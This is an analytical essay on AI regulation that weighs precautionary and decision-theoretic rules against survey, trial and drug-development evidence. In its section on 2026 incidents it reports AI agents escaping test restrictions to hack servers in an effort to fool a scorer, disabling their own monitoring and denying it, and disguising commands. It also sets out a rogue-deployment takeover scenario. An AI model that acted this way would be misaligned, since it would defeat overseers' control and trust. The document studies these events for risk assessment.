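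Gardiner's principle recommends precautions against the worst case when all of Rawls's conditions hold and the threat is realistic. This largely avoids Sunstein's charge of paralysis, because the principle favours one option over another instead of ruling out both. Gardiner thought climate change and genetically modified crops were good candidates, though the crops now look like a poor example. Whether AI is a better example depends on how well it meets each requirement.

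**Unknown odds.** AI probably meets this condition in part. *Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation* (Tokson, 2024) cites a survey in which most AI experts gave at least a 10% chance that advanced AI would lead to human extinction or something equivalent. These are informed guesses, since there is no record of past cases to calculate a frequency from. But if the guesses have any value, the odds are not completely unknown.

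**An unacceptable worst case.** Human extinction is plainly an unacceptable outcome. Restraint might have a terrible worst case too, since a society without advanced AI might be unable to stop a future pandemic. Extinction would still be worse than a pandemic with survivors, so maximin would favour a halt that made extinction impossible. But no halt could do that, if only because some group might break it in secret. If extinction is possible with or without a halt, both options have the same worst outcome and maximin favours neither.

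Phillips-Robins objects that regulators cannot decide which threats are realistic without using probabilities, which maximin was supposed to make unnecessary. For instance, they might accept a 0.01% chance of an accident at a nuclear plant but not a 0.001% chance that a laboratory would leak a new pathogen. This is a fair objection to any precise threshold, but a regulator can still dismiss some threats because nobody has described how they could happen. Loss of control over AI passes that modest test because OpenAI's models have already broken out of a test environment, though this is far from showing that a model could cause extinction.

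The condition in dispute is that decision-makers care little about the gains they forgo. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) lists the consequences of a wrong decision on the treaty that Yudkowsky and Soares propose. If governments wrongly refuse to sign, the consequence is extinction. If they wrongly halt AI, they may lose economic, scientific and medical benefits, and fall behind countries that ignore the treaty.

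Gardiner says that climate change meets the condition because the costs of stabilising emissions, though large, are manageable, especially compared with the potential damage. If that comparison were enough, AI would easily meet the condition too, since almost any benefit looks small next to human survival. But then the size of a catastrophe alone would be enough to meet the condition, and the principle could justify almost any sacrifice.

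Rawls's own wording is stricter. It requires that the chooser care little about gaining more than the guaranteed minimum, and people will differ on this. A healthy person in a rich country might be content with life as it is, but for someone with an incurable disease, the guaranteed minimum may be an early death. A government that chooses for both of them cannot say that it cares little about a cure. It could more credibly say that it cares little about the benefits lost to a restraint that left medical tools alone or lasted a few days.

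Another argument for precaution does not need this condition. Bermejo-Luque and Rodríguez-Alcázar discuss the view that imposing a risk on others without their consent is morally unacceptable. Playing Russian roulette with someone else's head is wrong even if the chance of death is tiny, though playing it with your own may be your own business. Most people have not agreed to bear the risks of frontier AI, so the argument has some force. Taken literally, however, it would also rule out driving, which imposes small risks on strangers. Patients have not consented to the treatment delays that restraint could cause either, although withholding a possible benefit may be less wrong than putting someone in danger.

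### Four objections to maximin

When Sunstein returned to the subject in 2023, he had come to accept, as *Dark Speculation* notes, that regulators must take account of Knightian uncertainty. He considered four objections to using maximin under such uncertainty and did not find all of them convincing.

One objection is that the argument for maximin is trivial. If people can remove an unknown danger of catastrophe for $1, of course they should pay. Actual disputes are about precautions that require people to give up a great deal, and Rawls's condition about gains is then not met. Sunstein gives the example of AI, where eliminating the worst cases would also lose society extraordinary gains in money, health and safety.

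Another objection, which economists raised against Rawls, is that only an infinitely risk-averse person would follow maximin. Phillips-Robins illustrates this with a drug that would probably save thousands of lives but has a 0.001% chance of a serious long-term danger that the trials missed. Maximin would require the regulator to reject it. Sunstein replies that examples like this include a probability, whereas maximin is meant for cases where nobody knows the probability. His reply does not help if the regulator knows the chance is small but not exactly how small.

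A third objection is that Knightian uncertainty does not exist. The economist Milton Friedman thought we may treat people as if they assigned a probability to every possible event, because their choices reveal one. Phillips-Robins applies this to government, arguing that a policymaker can decline a bet but must choose some policy, and that even doing nothing amounts to a bet about the danger. Sunstein answers that choices do not reveal the actual odds. If you draw a ball from an urn with an unknown mixture of blue and green balls, nobody can learn from your willingness to draw how many are blue. Sunstein seems to be right about this, though Phillips-Robins also seems to be right that policymakers have to choose. One regulator might act as though the chance of catastrophe were 0.1% and another, with the same evidence, as though it were 10%, and nobody could tell from their choices which number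 was better.

Sunstein takes most seriously the objection that pure Knightian uncertainty is rare. Officials can often put bounds on a chance, such as above 1% and below 5%. He agrees, but adds that exceptional cases do arise and that people are living with some now.

Sunstein concludes that the case for maximin depends on how much worse the worst outcome is and how much people lose by avoiding it. If a new technology might bring $2 billion a year in net benefits or cause a net loss of $10 million, a regulator who followed maximin would foolishly ban it to avoid the possible loss. Maximin could also lead a country to spend everything it has on preventing one remote catastrophe, leaving nothing for serious dangers that are 90% likely.

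He writes that strong protective measures are reasonable when genuine catastrophe is possible, its probability is unknown, and waiting to learn more would be imprudent. He names AI as an example, so he is less hostile to precaution about AI than his remark about lost gains suggests.

Tokson, a law professor, goes further and calls AI a prime example of a technology for which maximin is appropriate. *AI Snake Oil*, written by computer scientists, had argued that governments should not restrict AI on the basis of such uncertain estimates. Tokson replied that regulators have long acted on climate change and pandemics without exact figures, and that if they waited to quantify the danger of AI, they might act too late.

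That is a good answer to anyone who treats uncertainty as a reason to do nothing, but it does not establish that maximin is the right rule. Tokson also argues that experts can estimate the danger by multiplying the chances that developers build extremely capable AI, that they fail to align it, and that it then causes extinction. If those estimates are good enough to use, the situation is closer to risk than to Knightian uncertainty. Tokson supported California's SB 1047, which would have imposed basic safety requirements on developers, but the governor vetoed it two weeks after he wrote. The bill might have made a catastrophe less likely but could not have ruled one out, so the worst case would have been the same with or without it. A better argument for the bill was that it might reduce a very large danger at a modest cost.

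This also explains much of the apparent disagreement between Tokson and Sunstein. Sunstein warns of extraordinary losses from eliminating AI's worst cases, which would probably require a long halt. Tokson defends safety rules that would let development continue.

### Deciding with a range

A regulator who knows the range of possible costs and benefits may be able to decide without assigning probabilities. Sunstein calls this break-even analysis. Suppose a cybersecurity rule would cost $100 million and bring benefits between $150 million and $5 billion, and nobody can say which figure in that range is most likely. The rule is still worth adopting, because even the lowest benefit exceeds the cost. Similarly, if a technology has costs of $500 million and benefits between $600 million and $500 billion, banning it would be a mistake.

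The same method works for the earlier example of the delayed treatment, in which an eleven-day pause leads to about 15,000 deaths and a twenty-year halt to ten million. A catastrophe that killed everyone would take about eight billion lives. Counting only people alive today, the pause would have to lower the chance of that catastrophe by about one in 530,000 to save as many lives as it loses, and the halt by one in 800, or 0.125 percentage points.

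If analysts can say only that a restraint would lower the risk by between 0.01 and 1 percentage points, a pause would be worthwhile even at the lowest figure. For the twenty-year halt, the break-even point lies inside that range, so the method does not give an answer. Both results depend on how much the restraint lowers the risk, and evidence that AI is very dangerous does not by itself show that a particular pause would make it safer.

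Break-even analysis also fails when the ranges of possible costs and benefits are too wide. Sunstein imagines a technology whose costs run from zero to $900 billion or much more, including human extinction, and whose benefits vary about as widely. Many people describe AI in roughly this way.

Farber (2012), in *Uncertainty*, proposes a compromise for decisions where the odds are unknown. The decision-maker identifies the best and worst outcomes plausible enough to consider, then gives the worst a weight α between 0 and 1 and the best the remaining weight. When α is 1, the rule is maximin. A lower α gives more weight to the benefits.

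Farber applies the rule to climate change. He takes a loss of $1,000 trillion as the worst case and a deliberately generous gain of $1 trillion as the best. Even with α at 0.01, the weighted result is a loss of about $9 trillion, which justifies large investments in prevention. He recommends less caution for nanotechnology, whose benefits might be extraordinary. He would fund safety research and restrict uses that expose the public, but would probably not stop development.

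AI's possible benefits resemble those of nanotechnology, and its possible harm resembles that of climate change, so the result depends heavily on α. Farber regards α as a measure of optimism or pessimism that politicians and the public can understand, but it works in the calculation exactly as a probability of the worst case would. Officials who say they cannot estimate the chance of catastrophe would still have to choose an equivalent number, though with the advantage that they would have to choose it openly.

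### Can a precautionary rule be consistent?

Peterson (2006), in *The Precautionary Principle Is Incoherent*, made a more fundamental criticism. He proved two theorems showing that precautionary rules conflict with other reasonable requirements for making decisions. Stewart (2024), in *Deep Uncertainty and Incommensurability*, proved more general versions that hold even if people cannot compare every probability or rank every outcome.

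Suppose two plans for developing AI each have a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe. Plan A has a 60% chance of bringing cures and a 39% chance of bringing none. Plan B has a 39% chance of bringing cures and a 60% chance of bringing none. Under one version of the precautionary principle, people should reject whichever plan is more likely to cause a catastrophe, and plans with equal chances of catastrophe are equally acceptable, so people may choose either plan. But it is also reasonable to require people to choose the plan that makes a better result more likely, other things being equal, and only Plan A meets that requirement. The two rules are incompatible because Plan B would have to be both acceptable and unacceptable.

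Stewart's proof uses two catastrophes, one worse than the other, instead of this example's cures and no cures, but the contradiction arises in the same way. It is a serious problem for anyone who thinks only the chance of catastrophe matters. Others can avoid it by dropping the clause about equal treatment. They would then use the principle to reject the more dangerous plan and decide on other grounds when the dangers are equal. Stewart acknowledges that a supporter of precaution might do this.

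Dropping the clause does not avoid the problem, because the other theorem concerns a version without it. This version only requires people to reject a plan if it is sufficiently more likely than the alternative to cause an equally bad catastrophe, provided that neither chance is negligible. Suppose Plan C has a 1% chance of catastrophe and a 10% chance of cures, while Plan D has a 2% chance of catastrophe and a 90% chance of cures. If twice the chance counts as sufficiently more likely, the principle rules out Plan D, however many lives the cures would save.

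Stewart shows that this rule conflicts with the modest belief that in at least one such case the more dangerous plan would be acceptable. The conflict is unsurprising, since the rule allows no exceptions, but the theorem is useful because it shows how little a critic has to assume. In *On the Limits of the Precautionary Principle*, Stefánsson (2018) proves related results that also show how hard it is to reconcile precaution with any trade-off between catastrophic risks and ordinary goods.

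The first of Boyer-Kassem's three objections to Peterson's original argument is that it assumes people know the possible outcomes. Precaution may matter most when they do not, as when manufacturers used chlorofluorocarbons without knowing that they would damage the ozone layer. Stewart answers that the list of outcomes can be provisional and vague, but doubts that the precautionary principle has any interesting use without one. It might have some use if people had reason to expect unpleasant surprises. The economists Grant and Quiggin, whom *Decision Theory with Degree of Membership in the State Space* (2026) quotes, argue that an analysis of known risks will then underestimate the drawbacks of the less familiar option. It is uncertain whether people have reason to expect unpleasant surprises from AI, since a surprise could be a cure as well as a danger.

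Boyer-Kassem's second objection is that Peterson's second theorem assumes something supporters of precaution deny, that a better chance of ordinary benefits can make up for a greater chance of catastrophe. Many supporters hold that some outcomes are too bad for any benefit to compensate. In *The Precautionary Principle Has Not Been Shown to Be Incoherent* (2017), his answer to a reply by Peterson, he argued that such people are inconsistent only with a view they do not hold. This seems correct, and Stewart's weaker assumption does not change it. But people who hold this position must reject Plan D even if the cures would save millions of lives.

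His third objection is that Peterson's rule compares only the likeliest fatal outcome of each option. Boyer-Kassem imagines a team that has to repair a leaking nuclear plant. To add numbers to his example, suppose that one method would kill the team in only one situation, which has a 10% probability, and the other would kill them in five situations, each with a 4% probability. Under Peterson's rule, the team would compare 10% with 4% and choose the second method, although it is twice as likely to kill them. Stewart's version avoids this by adding up the probabilities of all the situations that lead to the same catastrophe, but it does not cover plans that could lead to several different catastrophes, as AI might.

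According to *The Precautionary Principle and Expert Disagreement*, Peterson suggested keeping precaution as a guide to what people should believe. Under this approach, regulators would prefer false alarms to missed dangers and would consider the views of all the experts. That could lead them to investigate early signs of danger in AI, but they would still need a rule for deciding how to respond.

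### Matching the rule to the case

Stewart suggests a way to combine precaution with trade-offs. A decision-maker starts with a range of reasonable probability estimates and keeps every option that has the highest expected value under at least one of them. From these, she chooses the option whose lowest expected value across the range is highest. Precaution is used only to choose among options that already have a reasonable case in their favour.

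Suppose experts agree only that developing AI at full speed has between a 1% and a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe. Success would be worth 100 units and a catastrophe would be worth −2,000. Pacing would halve the chance of catastrophe but reduce the value of success to 80, because some benefits would come too late. A halt would be worth 0 and, for simplicity, would carry no risk.

| Option | Expected value if the danger at full speed is 1% | Expected value if it is 5% | Worst outcome |
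|---|---|---|---|
| Full speed | 79 | −5 | −2,000 |
| Pacing | 70 | 28 | −2,000 |
| Halt | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Expected value favours full speed at 1% and pacing at 5%, so a decision-maker needs a better estimate of the odds to use it. Break-even analysis shows that pacing is better than a halt throughout the range, but it does not settle the choice between pacing and full speed. Maximin favours the halt and does not take into account that pacing halves the danger. Stewart's rule first removes the halt, which is never the best option, and then selects pacing, because its lowest value is 28, compared with −5 for full speed. A rule for avoiding regret would also select pacing here.

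*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) notes that researchers agree on little more than rejecting an option when another is at least as good in every possible circumstance and better in some. Beyond that, the choice of rule should depend on what the decision-maker knows.

Expected value works well when the evidence supports a fairly narrow estimate, as it may for familiar harms such as fraud or faulty medical software. It is less trustworthy when a tiny, poorly supported chance of extinction determines the result. Phillips-Robins, who prefers cost-benefit analysis to precaution, would therefore also require officials to give a plausible argument in words. Break-even analysis is better when people know only a range but one policy is preferable throughout it, as may be true of many short pauses and inexpensive safety tests.

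Maximin should be used only when the odds really are unknown, the restraint would remove the worst outcome, and people would lose little by it. A long worldwide halt fails the last condition if AI would bring important medical treatments. Using precaution as a tie-breaker is more suitable when reasonable estimates favour different policies, as they probably do for most large proposals to slow AI.

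Even the tie-breaker depends on which estimates count as reasonable. If the range in the example ran up to 10%, the expected value at 10% would be −110 for full speed and −24 for pacing. The halt would then be the best option under one reasonable estimate, and Stewart's rule would select it. The choice between pacing AI and stopping it therefore depends on whether the evidence justifies taking the higher figure seriously.

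## Judging how strong the evidence of danger is

A regulator choosing between pacing AI and stopping it needs to know whether a 10% estimate of the chance of catastrophe is reasonable or alarmist. An observation should raise her estimate only if it is more likely when AI is dangerous than when AI is safe. Suppose she starts at 5%, then learns of an incident that is three times as likely if AI will cause a catastrophe as if it will not. Her estimate should rise to about 14%. If the incident is equally likely either way, her estimate should stay at 5%, however frightening it was.

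A credible explanation of how the harm would come about is enough to justify a cheap safety test. This is roughly what Gardiner's realism condition requires. A halt lasting decades needs evidence that narrows down how likely the harm is, because people would lose so much if the threat turned out to be small.

Theoretical arguments can explain why an AI system might be dangerous, but they are a poor guide to how likely the danger is. In a 2012 paper, *The Superintelligent Will*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that an AI system with almost any goal would have reason to gather resources and avoid shutdown, because both would help it reach the goal. A system that had to prove theorems, for example, could prove more of them with extra computers and none if it were switched off. Whether real systems behave like this depends on how developers train them, and nobody can settle that by reasoning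 alone. Until companies built AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks by themselves, researchers had little behaviour to check the argument against, and much of the debate relied on expert opinion.

### What researchers and forecasters think

The newest large survey of AI researchers is *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, from AI Impacts, a research group that has polled authors at leading AI conferences since 2016. The group collected the answers in 2024. *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026) reports that over half of the respondents gave at least a 10% chance that AI would wipe out humanity or leave it permanently and severely disempowered.

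A year earlier, a question about the same outcome had produced a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). The mean was much higher because a minority gave very high figures. Grace, Sandkühler and Stewart reported that between 38% and 51% of respondents that year gave at least 10%, depending on the question's wording.

Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take part in the 2023 survey. In *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, he told Scientific American that many of the questions were written from the perspective of people who already feared doom. AI Impacts replies in its *FAQ* that researchers answered four versions of the question and that the medians were similar, at 5% for most and 10% for one. The result therefore does not depend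 on a single phrase, but all four versions asked about something like extinction, so they cannot show how much researchers think about it unprompted.

A team at University College London asked over 4,000 AI researchers about their worries more broadly. Karanam concluded in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that existential threats were not their main concern. Both surveys may be accurate, since a researcher can give extinction a 10% chance and still worry more about misinformation, which she sees every day.

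The answer also depends heavily on who is asked. The audience at a public event at Harvard gave a mean answer of 50.5% to a slightly altered version of the 2023 question. AI researchers know more about AI than a self-selected audience does, but that does not make them good at predicting its effects. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that researchers' median date for "high-level machine intelligence" moved 13 years closer, to 2047, between two surveys only a year apart, so either they had been badly wrong before or they were learning very quickly.

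Two other recent studies asked for forecasts with deadlines. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and may then revise their answers. In late 2025, 272 experts rated 24 kinds of risk, first assuming that nobody would add safeguards specific to AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the latest forecasting study on AI catastrophe, surveyed AI experts, members of the public and "superforecasters" (people with an unusually accurate record of predicting world events) from 19 May to 10 June 2026.

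| Study | Outcome | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts, 2024 | Human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, with no deadline | Over half of researchers gave at least 10% |
| Saeri and colleagues, late 2025 | More than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or comparable harm to institutions, by 2030 | Mean of 21.5% for AI with dangerous capabilities |
| Forecasting Research Institute, 2026 | AI directly causes the death of over 10% of humanity within five years, by 2100 | Expert median of 2% if AI progress is slow, 10% if it is rapid |
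| Forecasting Research Institute, 2026 | One AI-driven event kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion in damage, by the end of 2050 | Median of 62% for experts, 70% for superforecasters, 35% for the public |

A large enough financial loss would count towards either the 21.5% or the 62%, so neither figure is the chance of a disaster for civilisation. The median expert gave only a 1% chance that a tenth of humanity would die by 2030, even with rapid progress. Saeri and colleagues say that their numbers summarise belief and are not calibrated frequencies. Their 95% confidence interval of 16.9% to 26.4% is for the panel's average and does not account for the whole panel being wrong. Five of their 24 risks stayed above 10% even when the experts assumed that people would adopt practical safeguards.

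The Forecasting Research Institute defined slow progress as AI that is only a capable assistant to human workers, and rapid progress as AI that by 2030 can match or surpass the best humans at cognitive and physical tasks. Assuming rapid progress multiplied the experts' median estimate of the danger by 2100 by a factor of five, which fits the earlier point that AI's dangers and benefits arise in the same futures.

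Medians also hide how far informed people disagree. The institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a 2023 debate in which 22 forecasters and experts examined one another's arguments. The concerned group put the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, more than 160 times the sceptical group's 0.12%. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists well-known individuals' estimates of the chance of doom, from under 0.01% for the AI researcher Yann LeCun to 99.9% for the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, though they do not all mean the same thing by doom.

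Readers also have to check what forecasters were asked. *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* criticises an earlier report on the institute's panel for presenting one figure as the probability of rapid progress. The figure was the panel's estimate of the share of its members who would later say that progress had been rapid.

### A trial that found no clear effect

Expert opinion matters less where somebody has run an experiment. One common fear is that AI could help an untrained person make a biological weapon. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong and colleagues, 2026) tested part of that fear in a randomised trial with 153 novices in a real laboratory. Help from mid-2025 AI models made no significant difference to whether the novices completed a core set of biology tasks.

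This is good evidence against the claim that the chatbots of 2025 had already enabled anyone to make such weapons. A randomised trial of practical work tests that claim much better than a model's score on a written exam, because people can know what to do and still fail to do it.

The trial does not rule out a smaller effect. Suppose that 10% of novices would succeed without AI and 20% with it. A trial of this size, split into two equal groups, would fail to detect that doubling more than half the time. AI models have also improved a great deal since mid-2025. The trial did not test whether they could help a trained biologist, and it provides no evidence about loss of control.

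### The incidents of 2026

The best evidence on loss of control comes from things AI agents did without being asked. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could break into software it had chosen for the test. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company had reduced its usual safeguards and meant to keep the agents apart from one another and off the internet. The agents, most of them running a research model OpenAI never intended to release, found ways around both restrictions.

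OpenAI let two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, investigate at the company for six days. They published their findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). One of the three, Ajeya Cotra, wrote in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* that about 1,200 agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board. About 700 of the agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face.

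The agents were trying to cheat. They already had a way to get the answers to their tasks, but had read that an automated scorer might also check how they got them, and looked for ways to fool it. OpenAI's scorer didn't check this, so the attack gained them nothing.

The agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face servers and obtained some private data. They also gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters. OpenAI reported no effect on its customers' data, and Amodei described the economic damage as minimal.

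The attack shows that existing models can cooperate in large numbers, without instructions, against a target that no human chose. It also lends some support to Bostrom's argument, because some agents set aside their own tasks to collect access and credentials that might be useful to the group. That behaviour is more likely if misalignment is hard to remove than if ordinary training removes it. But the incident does not show that the agents had any goal beyond beating the test, and some of them refused to take part.

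The security company Recorded Future titled its sceptical analysis *The Hugging Face Incident Was a Governance Failure*. Recorded Future sells protection against attacks, so it has a commercial interest in the subject, but OpenAI's own account supports much of this reading. An OpenAI team had noticed unauthorised messages and internet access in late May. OpenAI had not switched on monitoring of the agents' written reasoning for these tests, and it later found that the monitoring would have raised an alarm more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI also found that the instructions and software it uses for ChatGPT could make such attacks over a hundred times less likely.

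Poor safeguards explain how the agents got out, but they don't fully explain why they tried. Cutting the failure rate a hundredfold may not be enough. If it fell from one run in ten to one in a thousand, a company that carried out a million runs would still have a thousand failures.

In another incident, in June, an OpenAI agent breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026) reported that the prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". A minor breach of one portal is weak evidence of what a stronger agent could do to a well-defended hospital or power grid. It is stronger evidence that disclosure can be slow, because the Australian government did not learn of the breach until September.

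On 20 October OpenAI described two cases in which agents had treated routine instructions as permission to weaken its safety monitoring. One agent then falsely denied doing so. According to ABC News's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026), the company thought this might be "benign" over-persistence but had no satisfying explanation. The immediate harm was to the monitoring. These cases do not show that the agents meant to escape notice, but their motive may matter little for safety, because a more capable system that disabled its monitoring by mistake would be as hard to watch as one that did it on purpose.

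METR has documented dozens of other incidents across the major AI companies, not just at OpenAI, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. The count will also rise if companies look harder for incidents, so an increase in reports does not necessarily mean that agents are behaving worse.

### From a swarm to a catastrophe

None of these incidents came close to a catastrophe, so using them as evidence that one could happen depends on what stronger systems would do. On 12 September 2026, Amodei wrote that he worried a similar swarm could be capable, in 6 to 12 months, of taking over the entire internet with a botnet (a network of hijacked computers). He wrote that this might cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

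This forecast covers March to September 2027 and assumes that agents become much more capable while remaining about as misaligned. Amodei had reason to expect the gain in capability, since he had seen AI progress speed up sharply from about the summer as AI systems did more of the work of building their successors. It is less certain that agents will remain as misaligned, because OpenAI is now training its agents to stop when a task is impossible and to distrust instructions from unauthorised sources, though nobody yet knows how well this will work. Even if the forecast comes true, damage on that scale would be a catastrophe by the Delphi study's threshold but not an irreversible disaster for civilisation.

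Cotra thinks that within about six months of late August 2026, frontier agents will probably be able to set up a "rogue deployment", a hidden group of agents running inside an AI company. In her scenario, the group disables the company's security, recruits newer and more capable models, and gradually takes over the company's work as people delegate more of it. Governments and armies that depend on those models might then lose power to them. She wrote that the July incident felt more than halfway to a full AI takeover.

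The scenario is plausible and worth planning for, but a vivid scenario is not evidence. Someone could write an equally gripping story whether AI was dangerous or safe, so the story alone should not raise anyone's estimate of the danger. Its details make it easier to believe but less likely to be exactly right. If agents had a 70% chance of completing each of five steps once they had completed the ones before, they would complete all five only 17% of the time. There is also no scale for measuring how close what happened in July came to a takeover.

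Critics can make too much of that arithmetic, because many routes may lead to the same disaster, and a small chance of each could add up to a large one. A better response is to check which steps have already happened. The investigators found that in about 7% of the transcripts they studied, agents had disguised a command by pretending to run a different one. They could not rule out that agents had tampered with logs after 13 July, the end of the period under investigation. Deception of this kind would help a hidden group survive, so finding it should raise the estimated chance of disaster somewhat.

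### The sceptics' case

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who wrote *AI Snake Oil*, set out the best-known alternative in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They compare AI to electricity and the internet, which changed the world. They reject the picture, common to utopians and pessimists, of AI as a separate species that is autonomous and potentially superintelligent. The AI Futures Project, which expects much faster change, identifies several of Narayanan and Kapoor's supporting claims in its reply, *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, including that society will adopt advanced AI slowly, that AI progress has speed limits, and that people can manage the risk by controlling AI systems even without aligning them.

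According to oliviahelens's summary in *AI is Not Normal Technology*, they argue that governments should reduce uncertainty and make society more resilient. They warn that drastic measures designed for an uncontrollable superintelligence would make things worse if AI turned out to be a normal technology.

The events of 2026 are mixed evidence for this view. The acceleration that Amodei reported is evidence against a low limit on how fast the technology can advance, but not against slow adoption. The Hugging Face incident shows that control can fail at a leading laboratory. But it suggests that fairly ordinary measures would have prevented most of the damage if OpenAI had used them, which is roughly what Narayanan and Kapoor would expect. Cases in which agents weaken the monitoring itself would be less reassuring.

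Ben Goertzel, who worked on human-level AI before the field had a name, accepts more of the case for concern. Goertzel (2026), in *The Depth-Psychology of Dario's Precalculatedly Abortive "AI Slowdown"*, agrees that the risks are real and that developers are proceeding without enough care. But he calls the thesis of Yudkowsky and Soares "extremely incorrect", and he thinks the warnings from AI companies mix sincere worry with self-interest and elitism. He sees evil as something that can happen to any person, company or country under pressure, usually in a struggle over limited resources, rather than as the trait of a fixed class of agents.

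If that is right, a hostile machine may be less of a worry than the race between AI developers. That race would still be dangerous, and the Delphi panel rated it among the most severe of its 24 risks. Goertzel's suspicion about motives is a reason to give less weight to what company leaders say. It is a weaker objection to the surveys because, as Alexander points out, most of the 1,580 researchers were academics with no company affiliation. He adds that the leaders giving these warnings also gave them before they had companies to promote.

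### What the absence of disaster proves

The absence of disaster after years of warnings is evidence of safety, but usually weak evidence. Suppose one expert believes that the chance of a catastrophe in a given year, if none has happened yet, is 1%, and another believes it is 10%. Three years without a catastrophe would have a 97% probability if the first expert is right and 73% if the second is. A regulator who had thought them equally likely to be right should now give the first a 57% chance, up from 50%.

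She should learn even less if the danger grows with capability. Few people who fear superintelligence expected the chatbots of 2023 to end civilisation, so its survival since then is little evidence against their view. Some failures may also be missing from the known record, as the Medicare breach was for the three months before Australia learned of it. A long period in which highly capable agents worked freely and outsiders could inspect every failure would be much better evidence of safety.

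For now, a regulator cannot dismiss either the 10% or higher chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment that so many researchers give, or the sceptics' 0.12%, although the sceptics gave their figure before the incidents of 2026. The best policy depends heavily on where in that range the true risk lies. With the values used earlier to compare full speed, pacing and a halt, the halt was best at a 10% risk. At 0.1%, full speed would be worth about 98 units, pacing 79 and the halt nothing.

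## Estimating the benefits that delay would postpone

The values in that comparison were made up. To get realistic ones, a regulator has to work out which benefits a restraint would delay and by how long.

The benefits of AI fall into three groups, which people often fail to distinguish. AI has already delivered some, such as helping programmers find and repair security flaws. Existing models will bring more as people learn to use them, even if nobody ever trains a better one. The rest need models stronger than today's, and a limit on frontier training would postpone only these. A hospital could adopt an existing model during a pause as easily as before, perhaps more easily if AI companies moved chips and engineers from training to serving customers.

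Other restraints would postpone more benefits. A rule against using finished models for certain purposes would delay benefits that need no further training. The MIRI draft's cap on unmonitored chips might also slow the spread of existing models, because people need chips to run models as well as train them.

### The claims for medicine

Amodei believes that AI could cure most major diseases in the next 5 to 10 years. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, expects even more from superintelligence, including cures for all diseases and therapies that restore old people to youthful health. Healthy people in their early twenties in rich countries have roughly a 0.07% chance of dying each year. Bostrom calculates that if everyone's chance fell to that level and stayed there, life expectancy would be about 1,400 years (1 divided by 0.0007).

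The arithmetic is correct, but it only measures how much such therapies would be worth and gives no reason to expect them by a particular date. The AI-designed drugs furthest along in trials each treat a single disease, so their results provide little evidence about rejuvenation.

Amodei's claim does have a date range, September 2031 to September 2036, so it is easier to check against how long drugs take to develop. He does not specify whether a disease counts as cured when researchers find the treatment or when patients can get it, which is usually several years later.

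### What AI-designed drugs have achieved

As of October 2026, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had not fully approved any drug discovered with AI, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker*. The closest is zasocitinib, a psoriasis pill owned by Takeda. In two large trials, 69% to 71% of patients who took it had clear or almost clear skin after 16 weeks, compared with 11% to 13% of those who took a placebo. Until now, usually only injected drugs had worked this well, according to AJMC (2026). Zasocitinib also beat an approved rival pill in a direct comparison, as Gardner (2026) reported in *Takeda’s $4B TYK2 drug tops Bristol Myers’ Sotyktu in head-to-head test*. The FDA should decide on zasocitinib in mid-March 2027, according to pharmaphorum's *FDA to decide on Takeda's psoriasis blockbuster hope in Q1* (2026).

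AI's share of the credit for zasocitinib is debatable. Nimbus Therapeutics, which discovered the drug, combined machine learning with physics-based simulation to assess more than 13,000 compounds. Its head of research has said he would not call zasocitinib the "first AI-approved drug", because Nimbus identified the compound in 2020. If the FDA approves zasocitinib in March, it will have taken six or seven years to get from discovery to approval, even though it did well in its trials.

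AI contributed more to rentosertib, Insilico Medicine's drug for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs. Generative AI identified both the protein to block and the molecule that blocks it. In a 12-week trial with 71 patients, lung capacity rose by 98.4 millilitres on the highest dose and fell by 20.3 millilitres on placebo. This is promising, but the trial was small and short. AJMC's *AI-Derived Therapy for IPF Shows Potential in Phase 2a Trial* quotes the investigators' call for longer trials with a larger and more varied group of patients.

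A larger trial began in China in September 2026, and its main results should arrive around October 2029. Patients with this disease typically live two to four years after diagnosis, PharmaVoice reports, so many of those diagnosed when the trial began will die before it ends. A limit on frontier training would not affect them, because the molecule already exists.

In clinical trials, companies test a drug for safety in phase 1, look for signs that it works in phase 2, and compare it with the alternative in phase 3. According to FDA figures that AIAIAI.FYI quotes, about 70% of drugs pass the first phase, 33% of those pass the second, and 25% to 30% of the remainder pass the third, so only six or seven of every hundred drugs that enter trials pass all three.

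AI may improve those odds, but the evidence is still limited. Bilodeau (2026), in *How well are AI-discovered drugs faring in the clinic?*, reports that AI drugs have tended to do better than others in phase 1, though this advantage may not last into later phases. One closely watched candidate, Verge Genomics's treatment for the nerve disease ALS, got no further than an early-stage trial. An analysis presented at a cancer conference in 2026 counted 117 AI-enabled drugs that had entered human trials. Of these, 60 had completed phase 1 and 8 had completed phase 2, according to the AI vendor IntuitionLabs. Many of the drugs may not have had time to complete phase 2, so the second figure can't be read as a failure rate.

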